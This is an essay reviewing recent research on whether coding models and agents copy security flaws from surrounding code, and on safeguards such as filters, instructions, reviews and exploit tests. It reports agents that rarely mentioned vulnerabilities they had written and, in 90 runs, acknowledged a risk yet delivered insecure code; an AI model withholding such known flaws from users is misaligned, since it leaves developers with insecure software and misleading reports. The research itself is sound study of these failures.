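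Current models have little trouble finding the error in a short program. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, put 610 single-line faults, including wrong operators, off-by-one numbers and wrong variables, into solutions to coding exercises. Three current models located 98.2% to 99.9% of them from the problem description and the code alone. Off-by-one faults were the hardest for the two weaker models, which still found 96% to 97% of these. All three models would very likely spot the `-=` in the bank function if asked.

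Daxerer and colleagues told the models that each program had exactly one bug, whereas a developer who pauses for a suggestion doesn't mention a bug and probably doesn't know of it. The near-perfect scores don't hold for large projects either. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents that searched whole repositories found under 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and at best 20.8% with software built to guide the search. The agents also found other real bugs.

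There is less evidence on what models do without being asked, and it is less encouraging. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that most models needed explicit prompts to detect errors in a coding task's premises. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), five models overwhelmingly recognised an incorrect instruction as wrong when asked to judge it, but still made more errors when they wrote code under that instruction. More reasoning did not help there, partly because it used up the space for the answer. Both results concern what the user tells the model, and a model might defer to an instruction more than to a line of code. Still, they show that a model that can recognise a mistake may not use that ability while writing code.

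*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for instructing agents to look for bugs. It tests whether agents foresee failures while doing another task. But the agents' own changes cause those failures, so the test doesn't cover bugs that were already in the code.

### Editors that can change earlier lines

Completion tools can now also correct what the developer typed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft report, describes how this works in Copilot. A completion still only continues the code at the cursor, but a next-edit suggestion can rewrite nearby code. In the older system, it could rewrite from two lines above the cursor to five lines below it, which would be enough to reach the `-=` in the bank function if the developer had just typed it.

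The older system used separate models and always ran the completion model first, even when a correction would have been better. In one example, a developer has typed `Fa` as the start of a class name in a program about penguins and the fish they eat. The completion model extends it to `FastingPenguin`. The new system uses a single model for every kind of edit, and it changes `Fa` to `Fish`. The model can suggest nothing, or it can output a list of lines to delete and add, anywhere in the file or in another file, so it can fix an earlier line and continue the code in the same response.

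This removes the constraint behind most of the drop in CodeGen-2B's score on the HumanEval set, but a model also has to choose the correction. Completion at the cursor still makes up more than 70% of the opportunities for a suggestion. Not every next-edit model learns to return to earlier code, either. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) lists as a limitation that its model assumes developers work from top to bottom.

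Microsoft measured speed and how often developers accepted or dismissed suggestions, but did not report how often the new model corrects a bug in the code it receives. The 1,896 code beginnings from 2023 could be used to test this, ideally with new problems added, since current models were probably trained on HumanEval. For each beginning, a researcher could record whether the tool fixes the operator, works around it, continues as if nothing were wrong or makes no suggestion. Testing the correct version of each would show how often the tool tries to fix code that was already right.

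## Coding agents and insecure code elsewhere in the repository

A coding agent can edit any file, not just continue the line a developer has just typed. It usually reads other parts of the project before it writes, so it may find a safe or an unsafe example to follow. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the effect of such examples by giving agents the same task in several versions of a repository that differed only in the security of the related code. Every agent they tested wrote less secure code when the related code was insecure than when it was secure.

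The measure throughout is the share of runs in which the agent's code works and withstands the exploits. Call it $S(R^+)$ when the related code is secure, $S(R^-)$ when it is insecure, and $S(R^\emptyset)$ when there is no related code. The gap between secure and insecure surroundings then splits into two parts:

$$S(R^+) - S(R^-) = \underbrace{S(R^+) - S(R^\emptyset)}_{\text{benefit of good examples}} + \underbrace{S(R^\emptyset) - S(R^-)}_{\text{harm of bad examples}}.$$

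### A new web application beside insecure ones

In the more controlled setting, the agents wrote the server side of 24 new web applications, each in four programming languages, for a total of 96 tasks. One application, for example, stores text templates and can import a template from a file path on the server. Each new application went into a folder next to up to five finished applications. The finished applications did other jobs, the agents did not need them, and the prompt did not mention them. But each could have at least one type of vulnerability that the new application could also have, such as path traversal or badly protected passwords.

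For every neighbour, Sun and colleagues prepared patches that each fix one type of vulnerability. The secure version has all the patches applied, and the insecure version has none. The agents were Claude Opus 5 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name). Each agent did each task three times. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no neighbours. The gain for Opus 5 and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol were calculated from the published averages and gaps.

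| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The effects are small. Over 864 runs, the three agents produced 29 fewer successful implementations with insecure neighbours and 38 more with secure ones. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 41. Taken alone, the drop with insecure neighbours could therefore be noise, but the gap of 67 between secure and insecure neighbours is very unlikely to be noise.

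Two further results suggest that the harm is real. All three agents changed in the same direction, and in a version of the test where the agents were told to follow the existing code style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether the effect was good or bad. Sun and colleagues worry that the harm could compound as each insecure contribution becomes an example for the next. That seems plausible, but they studied only a single contribution.

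The harm is also smaller than the 6.3 points Yu and colleagues found after inserting one insecure example. The comparison is loose, but one likely reason is that their models always had the example in the prompt, while an agent could work without opening the neighbouring applications.

### Missing code in real C and C++ projects

The other setting is closer to everyday work. Sun and colleagues took known memory-safety flaws from open-source projects. Such flaws let a program read or write outside the memory meant for it. They cut out the code around each flaw and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the danger. They then edited similar code elsewhere in the repository by hand, adding or removing safety checks, so that each task had a secure and an insecure version, one of which was the original repository.

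Finding suitable cases took a lot of manual work. A review of about 50 of the 253 candidates from the search yielded 20 pairs of tasks from five projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC.

An agent succeeded if the project compiled and a known exploit did not reproduce the original flaw. Before the experiment, the researchers ran each exploit against the historical flawed code and its repair, in both versions of the repository. The exploit worked against the flawed code and failed against the repair every time, so the edits to the related code had not changed the test. The functionality check is weaker than in the web setting, because any code that compiles counts as functionally correct.

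Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joined the other three agents for this part, and each agent did each task five times. The surrounding code had a far larger effect here. Success rates were 25.0 to 49.0 percentage points higher in secure contexts than in insecure ones, with an average gap of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with a success rate of 91.0% in secure contexts and 42.0% in insecure ones. Each agent had 100 runs in each context, so even the smallest gap is well beyond the noise between runs. But 20 tasks from five projects are a narrow sample, and the researchers chose them because the repository contained similar code, so the average gap is weak evidence about tasks without such code.

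Without an $S(R^\emptyset)$ for these tasks, we can't tell how much of the 35.4-point gap comes from the harm done by insecure code and how much from the help given by good examples. In the web applications, good examples accounted for slightly more than half of the gap. If the same were true here, insecure code would have lowered the success rate by perhaps 15 points, which is still a lot. Its actual share could be anywhere from none to all of the gap.

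Sun and colleagues think the gap is larger in this setting because the agents have to study the surrounding code to do the task. Another reason may be that the related code performs nearly the same operation as the missing code, so an agent can reuse it almost unchanged.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Wu and colleagues, who found no significant difference between vulnerable and repaired functions. If a snippet mainly influenced which functions and structure a model uses, the secure and insecure versions should have had similar effects here too, but the gap was large. However, Wu and colleagues tested older models outside any repository and seem to have detected vulnerabilities with a prompted model, which would identify a single missing check less reliably than an exploit aimed at that check.

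### The missing bounds check

The paper includes full records of two runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the OpenSC tasks. OpenSC has separate source files for different brands of smart card. The agent had to complete a function for one brand, SetCOS, that builds the path of a new file on the card. The function starts with the path of the parent folder and appends a two-byte identifier. If a file with that path already exists, it increases the identifier and tries again.

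A very similar function for another brand, MyEID, does the same thing. In simplified form, its core looks like this:

```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.len >= MAX_LEN - 2)        /* only in the secure version */
    return ERROR;
path.value[path.len++] = id / 256;
path.value[path.len++] = id % 256;
```

The array that holds the path has a fixed size. Without the check, the program writes past the end of the array if the parent path already fills it.

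The agent read the MyEID function in both runs. In the insecure repository, it wrote that the function "contains the same path-allocation pattern" and generated the block without the check. The project compiled, and the exploit crashed it. In the secure repository, the agent wrote that it was "applying that block verbatim" and generated the block with the check, and the exploit failed.

The agent copied the MyEID code line for line in both runs, including the variable names and a comment about the identifier. The defect is a missing check on path length, and when the check was added to the code the agent was shown, it also appeared in the output. The agent didn't need to infer that the project omits path-length checks, because the complete block, without the check, was already in its context.

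The agent seems to have done the same thing in both the secure and insecure runs. In the secure run, the check came with the rest of the block, so its presence doesn't show that the agent was being more careful.

Recall from training is harder to rule out in a single case. The historical SetCOS code lacked the check and a later fix added it, so a model that had seen both versions might reproduce either. In the insecure run, the agent searched the repository's history for an earlier version of the file but found only the one without the check. Recall alone wouldn't explain why the output matched the neighbouring code in each run, but with only one run per context, the match could be chance.

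Sun and colleagues don't report how closely the other outputs match the related code, so some agents may have written their own code in the same unsafe style. The example therefore shows one way a missing check can get into a new function, but not how often agents introduce one this way.

### Insecure code of a different kind

The success rate may have been lower beside insecure applications because an agent that reads sloppy code writes sloppier code of every sort, as Codex seemed to do in the 2021 evaluation. If so, the type of flaw in the neighbouring applications shouldn't matter.

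To test this, Sun and colleagues gave the agents neighbours whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new application. For instance, an application that never runs system commands can't have a command-injection flaw. They also told the agents to follow the existing code style. This instruction had strengthened the effect of relevant neighbours, so it should have made any general drop in security easier to see. Security changed only slightly, rising for some agents and falling for others.

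That suggests the agents carry over specific flaws rather than writing worse code in general. It isn't decisive, because an application with entirely different vulnerabilities probably also does a different kind of work. An agent might find less code in it to reuse, whether secure or insecure, and pay less attention to it.

A follow-up test addresses most of this objection. The researchers gave the neighbours one type of vulnerability, kept them secure against all the others, and counted how often exploits of each type succeeded against the new application. A flaw was more common in the new code when the neighbours had it than when there were no neighbours. The largest increases were for badly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser). When the neighbours were secure against one type of flaw but had another,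 the changes in the first type were again small and inconsistent. These neighbours were still relevant to the task, so a lack of reusable code can't explain the weak effect.

These results don't rule out a small general drop. In the follow-up test, the neighbours contained a secure example of whatever the researchers were measuring, and copying it might have protected the new code from a decline elsewhere. The main effect in this setting was only a few points, so a general drop of one or two points would be hard to detect. But a general drop can't be the main explanation, because the effect mostly disappeared when the neighbours had unrelated flaws.

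### Asking agents about their own code

Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about the vulnerable code they had written in the insecure C and C++ repositories. The researchers continued each conversation in two separate branches, asking the agent in one to review its implementation for bugs and in the other to explain why it had written the code that way. They classified the answers by hand.

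| Share of answers | Average | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review identified the vulnerability | 69.9% | 75.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% |
| Explanation cited a similarly vulnerable site | 76.5% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 75.0% |

A review counted only if it named the specific flaw, so a general warning about memory safety was not enough. There were at most 60 implementations per agent, and the percentages suggest that only about 30 of them were vulnerable. With samples this small, the differences between agents mean little.

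The reviews show that an agent can often recognise a flaw it has just written. This is better evidence than a test on someone else's code, since the model, flaw and conversation are the same. But the reviews don't show that the agent recognised the flaw while writing, because a direct question about bugs gave it a reason to look for them that the original task did not. The agents were asked only about vulnerable implementations, so the reviews also don't show how often an agent would report the same flaw in safe code.

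Without such a prompt, the agents rarely mentioned the problem. Two language models independently judged the agents' final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the vulnerability in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents can put consistency with the repository ahead of security. The explanations fit that reading, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the agent reuses the nearest working example without considering its security. The remedy would be to change the agent's priorities in the first case and to add a step that makes it check security in the second.

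### How much an explanation proves

A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may be plausible without being true. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these models cannot access the internal processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

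*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's explanations are faithful, which is to change one factor in the input and see whether the model's decision changes. Let $I = 1$ if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, and let $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions that factor and 0 if it doesn't. A faithful explanation mentions the factor exactly when it affected the decision, so $I$ and $M$ should be strongly correlated over many cases.

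The 76.5% figure measures only $M$, and only in tasks where the related code was insecure and the output was vulnerable. An agent that claimed to have followed existing code after every task would have scored higher, whether or not that code had influenced it. To apply the check, a researcher would also need to collect explanations for tasks where repairing the related code makes no difference, and see whether the agent cites that code less often in those tasks.

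The paired repositories provide evidence about $I$ only for whole groups of runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 58 of 100 runs failed in the insecure context and 9 of 100 in the secure one, so about 84% of the failures in the insecure context depended on the state of the related code. A similar share of explanations cite it, but GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the agents that had to explain themselves, and the similarity doesn't show that the explanations are right in individual cases.

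The explanations may also be accurate because the agents still had the whole conversation in context when they answered, including the files they had opened and their own comments. An agent that had written that it was reusing a neighbouring function, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, could have looked this up. Its explanation would then be a fair summary of what it had done, but not evidence that it knew why it had overlooked the missing check. The experiment with secure and insecure repositories is much stronger evidence of cause than anything the agents wrote about it.

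### Whether the agents remembered the original code

All 20 C and C++ tasks come from public projects, so the models may have seen the missing code in training. Sun and colleagues checked the run records for signs of this. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in 50.0% of its runs, and the other agents did so in at most 3.5%. No attempt succeeded, because the agents had no network access.

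The agents rarely said in their messages that they remembered the original code (1% or less). But GLM 5.3, the only agent whose reasoning the researchers could read, said so in its reasoning in 64.0% of its runs. The other agents' reasoning might be similar. Sun and colleagues did not check whether the memories were accurate, since it was unclear which version of the code an agent meant.

Memorization can't easily explain the gap, because the project and the missing code were the same in both contexts, but it could still contribute. Neighbouring code without its check may resemble the older state of the project and lead the model to reproduce the older, flawed version of the missing code, while neighbouring code with the check may lead it to reproduce the repaired version.

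### Suggestions that draw on recent edits

Editors that make next-edit suggestions also collect code from across a project, though the developer still accepts or rejects each change. Lyu, Tang and colleagues examined how two of these editors build their prompts in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026). Besides the code near the cursor, the prompt can include files the developer recently viewed, definitions from other files, and a history of recent edits, including text the developer has since undone.

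Lyu and colleagues built 410 Java test cases around twelve kinds of risky situation and ran each ten times on Zeta, the open model behind the editor Zed. An average of 74.44% of the results across the twelve kinds were insecure. They then tried 120 of the cases by hand in each of four editors (Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed), where an average of 77.92% of the results were insecure. They stress that they designed the cases to provoke failures, so these figures are not the rate of insecure suggestions in ordinary work.

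Only some of the situations involve a flaw that the model has been shown:

| Insecure material in the context | Zeta | Average of four editors |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in a recently viewed file | 70% | 77.5% |
| Unsafe database query in the edit history | 33% | 55% |
| Password that the developer typed and then undid | 100% | 90% |
| Unsafe file handling in test code from another file | 100% | 100% |

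The secret keys and deleted passwords are the clearest evidence of copying here. A model is very unlikely to guess a random key, so a key that appears in a suggestion must have come from the context. An unusual constant serves the same purpose in a controlled experiment. The deleted passwords also show that removing a flaw from the file doesn't necessarily remove it from the prompt.

The other two rows are less clear. In the database cases, the code at the cursor already used safe queries, so the models had both a good and a bad example to follow. Rates ranged from 0% in Zed to 80% in Cursor, with ten cases per editor. The file-handling result has no comparison with a clean context. A high rate doesn't require a bad example, because Zeta chose an insecure encryption or hashing method in 90% of cases with no insecure code in view.

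Developers may not catch many of these suggestions. Lyu and colleagues also analysed 269 survey responses from developers, mostly professionals and students. Of the respondents, 81.1% had noticed insecure suggestions, but only 12.3% reported checking suggestions explicitly for security.

### Separating copied text from a carried-over flaw

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents could always read the insecure code in full and were never asked to finish a fragment of a flawed pattern. The results could therefore show the form of pattern completion in which a model applies a flaw it has seen to different code, but not whether an agent would supply the missing part of a flawed pattern.

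The web applications come closest to this. The neighbouring applications serve other purposes, so an agent can't complete its task by pasting in a whole one. But many vulnerabilities fit into one or two lines that work almost anywhere. A call that hashes a password with an outdated function works as well in an invoice service as in a quiz, and an agent could copy it by changing at most a variable name. Such copying would explain the rise in badly protected credentials.

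The simplest next step would be to compare each vulnerable output with the related code, and Sun and colleagues have published their tasks and test programs. Matching lines would suggest copying, while a flaw in code that resembles nothing in the repository would suggest pattern completion or the agent's base rate of insecure code.

Shortening the neighbours, as Huang and colleagues did with comments, would work less well for omissions such as the missing length check. Changing their programming language might be more informative. In the published experiment, the neighbours always used the same language and framework as the new application. If a new Go application became less secure beside insecure Python applications, the agent could not have pasted the faulty lines. It would have had to translate a particular passage or follow the same unsafe practice in its own code. If new Go applications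 became less secure only beside insecure Go applications, that would suggest that the agents mainly reuse text.

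## When a model can be trusted not to repeat a defect it was shown

Every agent that Sun and colleagues tested wrote less secure code when the related code was insecure. A developer can change what the model reads or check what it writes, and the right choice depends partly on where the defect comes from. The table lists each safeguard's intended effect.

| Safeguard | Copying from the prompt | Pattern completion | Recall and base rate |
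|---|---|---|---|
| Block output that matches flagged code | Stops verbatim copies, misses edited ones | No effect | No effect |
| Delete part of the snippet | Stops it if the deciding part is gone | Little effect if the rest suggests the flaw | No effect |
| Label the snippet, or tell the model to ignore it | Stops it if the model complies | Stops it if the model complies | No effect |
| Remind the model about security | May reduce it | May reduce it | May reduce them |
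| Delete the whole snippet | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Repair the snippet, or add a secure example | Gives the model better code to copy | Gives the model a better pattern | May reduce them |
| Review or test the output | Catches flaws the reviewer or test can detect | Same | Same |

### Filters and partial deletion

A filter that blocks long matches between the output and flagged code works only if the model repeats the flaw word for word. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a filter, but results from Yu and colleagues suggest how much it could catch. They labeled 19% of the exploitable outputs as resembling an insecure example in the context, and static analysis detected 60% of the code that their exploits broke. If static analysis flagged the insecure examples at the same rate, a filter that compared structure would catch about 11% of the exploitable outputs (0.19 ×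 0.60), and one that required matching text would catch fewer.

Such a filter would also add little to an ordinary scan of the output, because a scanner that recognises a flaw in the original will usually recognise it in an exact copy. It would mainly help when a person has marked code as bad for a reason the scanner can't detect. Blocking every long match, flagged or not, would also stop useful copying, such as the OpenSC block that included its length check.

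Deleting part of a snippet helps only if the deleted part contains the flaw and the rest doesn't suggest it. When Huang and colleagues deleted half of each comment, extra defects were between 42% and 128% of their level with the full comments, depending on the tool and model. Few developers would delete half a snippet on purpose, but a tool may do so when it shortens a file to fit the prompt, and this offers little protection.

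### Labels and instructions to ignore the snippet

Huang and colleagues also tested two kinds of warning with the whole snippet left in place, one of which was a tag reading "Vulnerable" before and after each defective comment. With this tag, defects were still more common than with no comment, by an average of 14.91% in Copilot with GPT-4o, 16.81% in Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19.69% in Copilot with Claude and 32.01% in Cursor with GPT-4o.

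Without the tag, the average increases ranged from 20.69% to 25.07%. The tag helped somewhat in two of the four combinations, lowering the average count by about 30 files per 1,000 in Copilot with GPT-4o and in Cursor with Claude. It made almost no difference in Copilot with Claude, and in Cursor with GPT-4o the count rose by about 30.

The tag is a single word that doesn't name the flaw or ask for anything, so the model has to work out what is wrong with the code and avoid it. The tags come from an editor plugin that the researchers wrote mainly to alert developers. As they describe it, the plugin checks whether a comment contains code but not whether that code is defective, so in everyday use it would put the same tag on harmless snippets.

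In the other test, which covered only comments one line below the completion point, the researchers told the tools not to refer to the commented-out code. The number of defects fell by between 4.93% and 21.84%, which they consider insufficient.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because they include defects that the tools would have written without the comment. An instruction to ignore the comment can't be expected to prevent those. A fairer measure is how much of the increase caused by the comment the instruction undid. Let $B$ be the number of defects with no comment, $F$ the number with the comment and $I$ the number with both the comment and the instruction. Then

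$$\text{share of the increase undone} = \frac{F-I}{F-B}.$$

For Copilot with GPT-4o, this is $(567-471)/(567-394) = 96/173$, or about 55%. The table gives the same calculation for all four combinations, using the counts for that one position.

| Tool and model | No comment | Comment | Comment and instruction | Cut in all defects | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 | 16.93% | 55% |
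| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 | 10.00% | 29% |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 | 21.84% | 149% |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 | 4.93% | 23% |

In Cursor with GPT-4o, deleting the comment would have cut defects by only 14.6% (73 of 499). The instruction removed 36 more defects than that, but by the rough rule for separate samples, chance could produce a difference of up to 43, so the extra reduction may be noise. The instruction could also have made the model more careful in general, but the researchers did not test the instruction without a comment. The comment's effect was also unusually small at this position in Cursor with GPT-4o, which makes the 149% look more impressive than it is.

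With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 70% of the increase remained in both tools. The instruction therefore seems to give only partial protection, and how much depends heavily on the model. Both models date from 2024, and the tests used Copilot 1.257.0 and Cursor 0.44.11. Nobody seems to have repeated either test with newer models, which may follow such an instruction better.

### Cautions and reminders for coding agents

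Sun and colleagues provide more recent evidence on instructions, though they studied agents that read live code. In the C and C++ projects, telling the agents to explore the repository and follow its structure and style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings from 25–49 percentage points to 39–55. A developer could easily give that instruction to keep code tidy, without thinking about security.

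They also tried a caution not to bring in bugs from existing code and, separately, a general reminder to follow security best practices. Gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either one. The caution worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the reminder for GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

In these projects, both instructions raised every agent's success rate next to insecure code. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 42% to 68% next to insecure code and from 91% to 100% next to secure code. A narrower gap alone wouldn't show this improvement, because the gap could also narrow if agents learned less from secure code.

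The drawback of the caution is clearer in the web applications. Compared with no instruction, the caution brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighbouring applications, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. But with the caution, all three agents benefited less from secure neighbours than they did when told to follow the existing style. The caution seems to make agents rely less on existing code of any kind, whereas a developer wants them to reject only the bad code.

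The general reminder greatly improved the web applications that agents wrote with no neighbours, so it also lowers the base rate. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when models saw only the file they had to complete. A security reminder raised the share of secure outputs from 12.6% to 13.9%, but it lowered the share of working code by 1.8 points because some of the code now rejected legitimate input. One likely reason for the difference is that many of their tasks depend on rules found elsewhere in the project, such as permission rules, which a reminder can't supply. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, chose C and C++ tasks for which the repository contained the information needed for a secure solution.

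More specific warnings don't necessarily solve the problem. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet on 186 tasks from real projects, with a general security reminder already in the prompt. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks, but slightly lowered the share that worked, secure or not. The model is now old, but the result shows that a model can know the category of a flaw without knowing how to avoid it in a particular program.

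Other wording can have a larger effect. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) took 70 vulnerabilities that AI agents had introduced into real applications, restored each application to its state before the mistake and repeated the request. With a short prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the vulnerability in 54 of 210 runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced this to 23 runs, and adding a set of security instructions to the agent's software reduced it to 25. A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 96, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally.

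The researchers removed the vulnerability before each run, so these experiments mainly concern the base rate. They suggest that a developer can lower it with a few words, but they don't show whether the same words would protect against a flaw still in the code.

### Removing the defect or supplying a secure example

Deleting the whole defective snippet works against both copying and pattern completion, as long as no other copy reaches the model. The model still produces defects at its base rate, so removing the comments that Huang and colleagues inserted would have reduced the number of defective files by only 17% to 20%, averaged over all positions.

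At least in the web applications, repairing the insecure neighbouring code would have helped the agents more than deleting it (7.8 points against 3.4). Sun and colleagues recommend fixing existing vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work.

The main difficulty is finding the flaws to repair, because scanners miss many vulnerabilities. Old versions of the code may also remain in the editor's record of recent edits or in the project's history, where a model can still read them.

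Adding a secure example helps only if the model reuses it correctly. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, adding the missing safeguards to the best ordinary context raised the share of secure outputs by 5.9 points. Putting the safeguard in the middle of a 64,000-token context lowered the share by 5.9 points, compared with 0.6 points in a 4,000-token context. Giving the safeguard an uninformative name lowered it by 3.1 points. A short, clearly named example close to where the model is writing is therefore probably better than a large collection of project files.

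Models may write insecure code even when shown a good example. For the OpenEMR task, Yu and colleagues gave the models the relevant permission check, and the models wrote secure code in 12 of 18 attempts. In four of the other six, the code included the right check but ran it only after processing the request, an error that a text comparison would miss.

The inserted exemplars also showed that a secure example doesn't cancel out an insecure one. A developer who knows of both should repair the insecure code instead of hoping the model follows the secure one.

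### Reviewing the output

Reviewers look for defects in the finished code, so they can catch a defect whether the model copied it, completed a pattern or recalled it from training. Review works only if the reviewer recognises the flaw and someone then fixes it without breaking anything else.

Models are fairly good at recognising vulnerabilities in their own code when asked directly. The agents that Sun and colleagues questioned identified about 70% of theirs. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 cases (78.7%) in which a theorem prover had shown their code to be vulnerable, while CodeQL flagged none of 90. Neither test of the models measured false alarms.

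Asking for a review in the original prompt does much less. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, adding "review your changes" reduced the number of runs with the vulnerability from 54 to 50 of 210, which could easily be chance. The prompt did not mention security, so the agent may not have checked for it. Across all configurations, 434 runs reintroduced the vulnerability, and in 90 of these the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. A useful review therefore needs a rule that blocks the change until someone has dealt with the problem.

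Some developers start a new session for the review, hoping that a model without the earlier conversation will be less biased toward the code. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work, ten of them code, each with five planted errors. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. One review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be chance, while a second review in that session scored 21.7%. A fresh session seems worthwhile for a second review, but the evidence doesn't show that it beats a single review in the original session.

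The fresh reviews found 27% of the planted errors, far below the 70% and 79% in the security tests. The tasks differed, since most of the material wasn't code and many errors were minor. Song's automatic matching of reports to errors may also have missed some correct reports. Still, the contrast suggests that the high recognition rates apply to a narrow question about code with a serious flaw, and that a general request to check everything may catch much less.

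The best evidence for the effect on the final program comes from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They gave 116 recent programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then saw the problem and the draft and wrote the final program, but could not run code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
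|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review greatly improved the weaker writer's results, but it had no effect on the stronger writer's results or made them worse. The best result after reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts was still slightly below Claude Opus 4.7's result without review. The reviewer may simply have solved the problem again, in which case its own ability would limit the benefit. The errors were also in self-contained exercises, so the writer had no flawed repository code to copy.

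The broken programs point to a more general problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models can criticise correct code too harshly, and that more elaborate review prompts can make this worse. A reviewer that only reports problems can't break the code, but someone then has to judge each report. The repairs that Dinh and colleagues tested for buggy beginnings also damaged code that had no bug.

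### Tests and exploits

Passing functional tests gives little assurance that code is secure. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities for *Last Secure Code Benchmark* and gave them to six agents without mentioning security. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined result, yet about two thirds or more of its working solutions were insecure. The tasks came from difficult, serious vulnerabilities, so the share of insecure solutions should be lower for everyday code.

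A developer who knows which defect the model has seen can test for that defect. The test needs to check what the program does, because a check of the source text can be easy to fool. Wu and colleagues examined existing security tests, some of which searched the source for particular text, so a solution could pass by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests as attacks on the running program. As a control, they pasted the repaired lines into the vulnerable code as comments and made sure that the code still failed the tests.

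Testing code with one attack may not be enough, however. Yu and colleagues wrote three variations of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the malicious input differently. They found that 7.3% of the code that had withstood the original exploit failed against at least one variation. Random testing can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but it mostly finds crashes and hangs, so it would not detect a missing permission check.

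Combining several safeguards can work well. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten Linux utilities from their manuals. Agents wrote the tests before the code, worked on small tasks in fresh sessions and audited the result. They weren't allowed to consult the existing source code, which kept its flaws out of their context. Under random testing, the new programs were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones, though more likely to hang. The comparison doesn't show how much the audit contributed, or whether the same process would work in a repository full of insecure examples.

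### When trust is better founded

Judging by the web applications, a flaw that can't occur in the new code is a fairly small concern. If the flaw can occur there, the developer has much less reason to trust the output, especially if the task requires the agent to study the flawed code.

The best results came when the related code was secure and the prompt mentioned security. In those conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 runs on the C and C++ tasks. When the related code was insecure, it failed in 32 of 100 runs, even with the same reminder. The 100 successes cover only 20 tasks, each attempted five times and tested for one known flaw, so they don't show that the agent would be safe in other projects.

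Trusting a model in one tool also doesn't justify trusting it in another, since the position of a defective comment mattered far more in Copilot than in Cursor with the same two models. A new version of a tool may select or arrange the context differently even if the model stays the same. The evidence on agents is more current, since it includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, and newer models still have the problem.

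The remaining risk depends on how well someone checks the output. If a review caught 70% of the 32 failures by GPT-5.6 Sol, about 10 insecure or broken results per 100 would still get through. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the 70% comes from other agents and flaws that remain after a reminder may be harder for a reviewer to spot. An exploit test for the known flaw would catch more of them, but it has to run on every change because the same setup can produce different results. Deng and colleagues ran each combination of vulnerability and configuration three times, and in 22% of cases some runs reintroduced the vulnerability while others did not.
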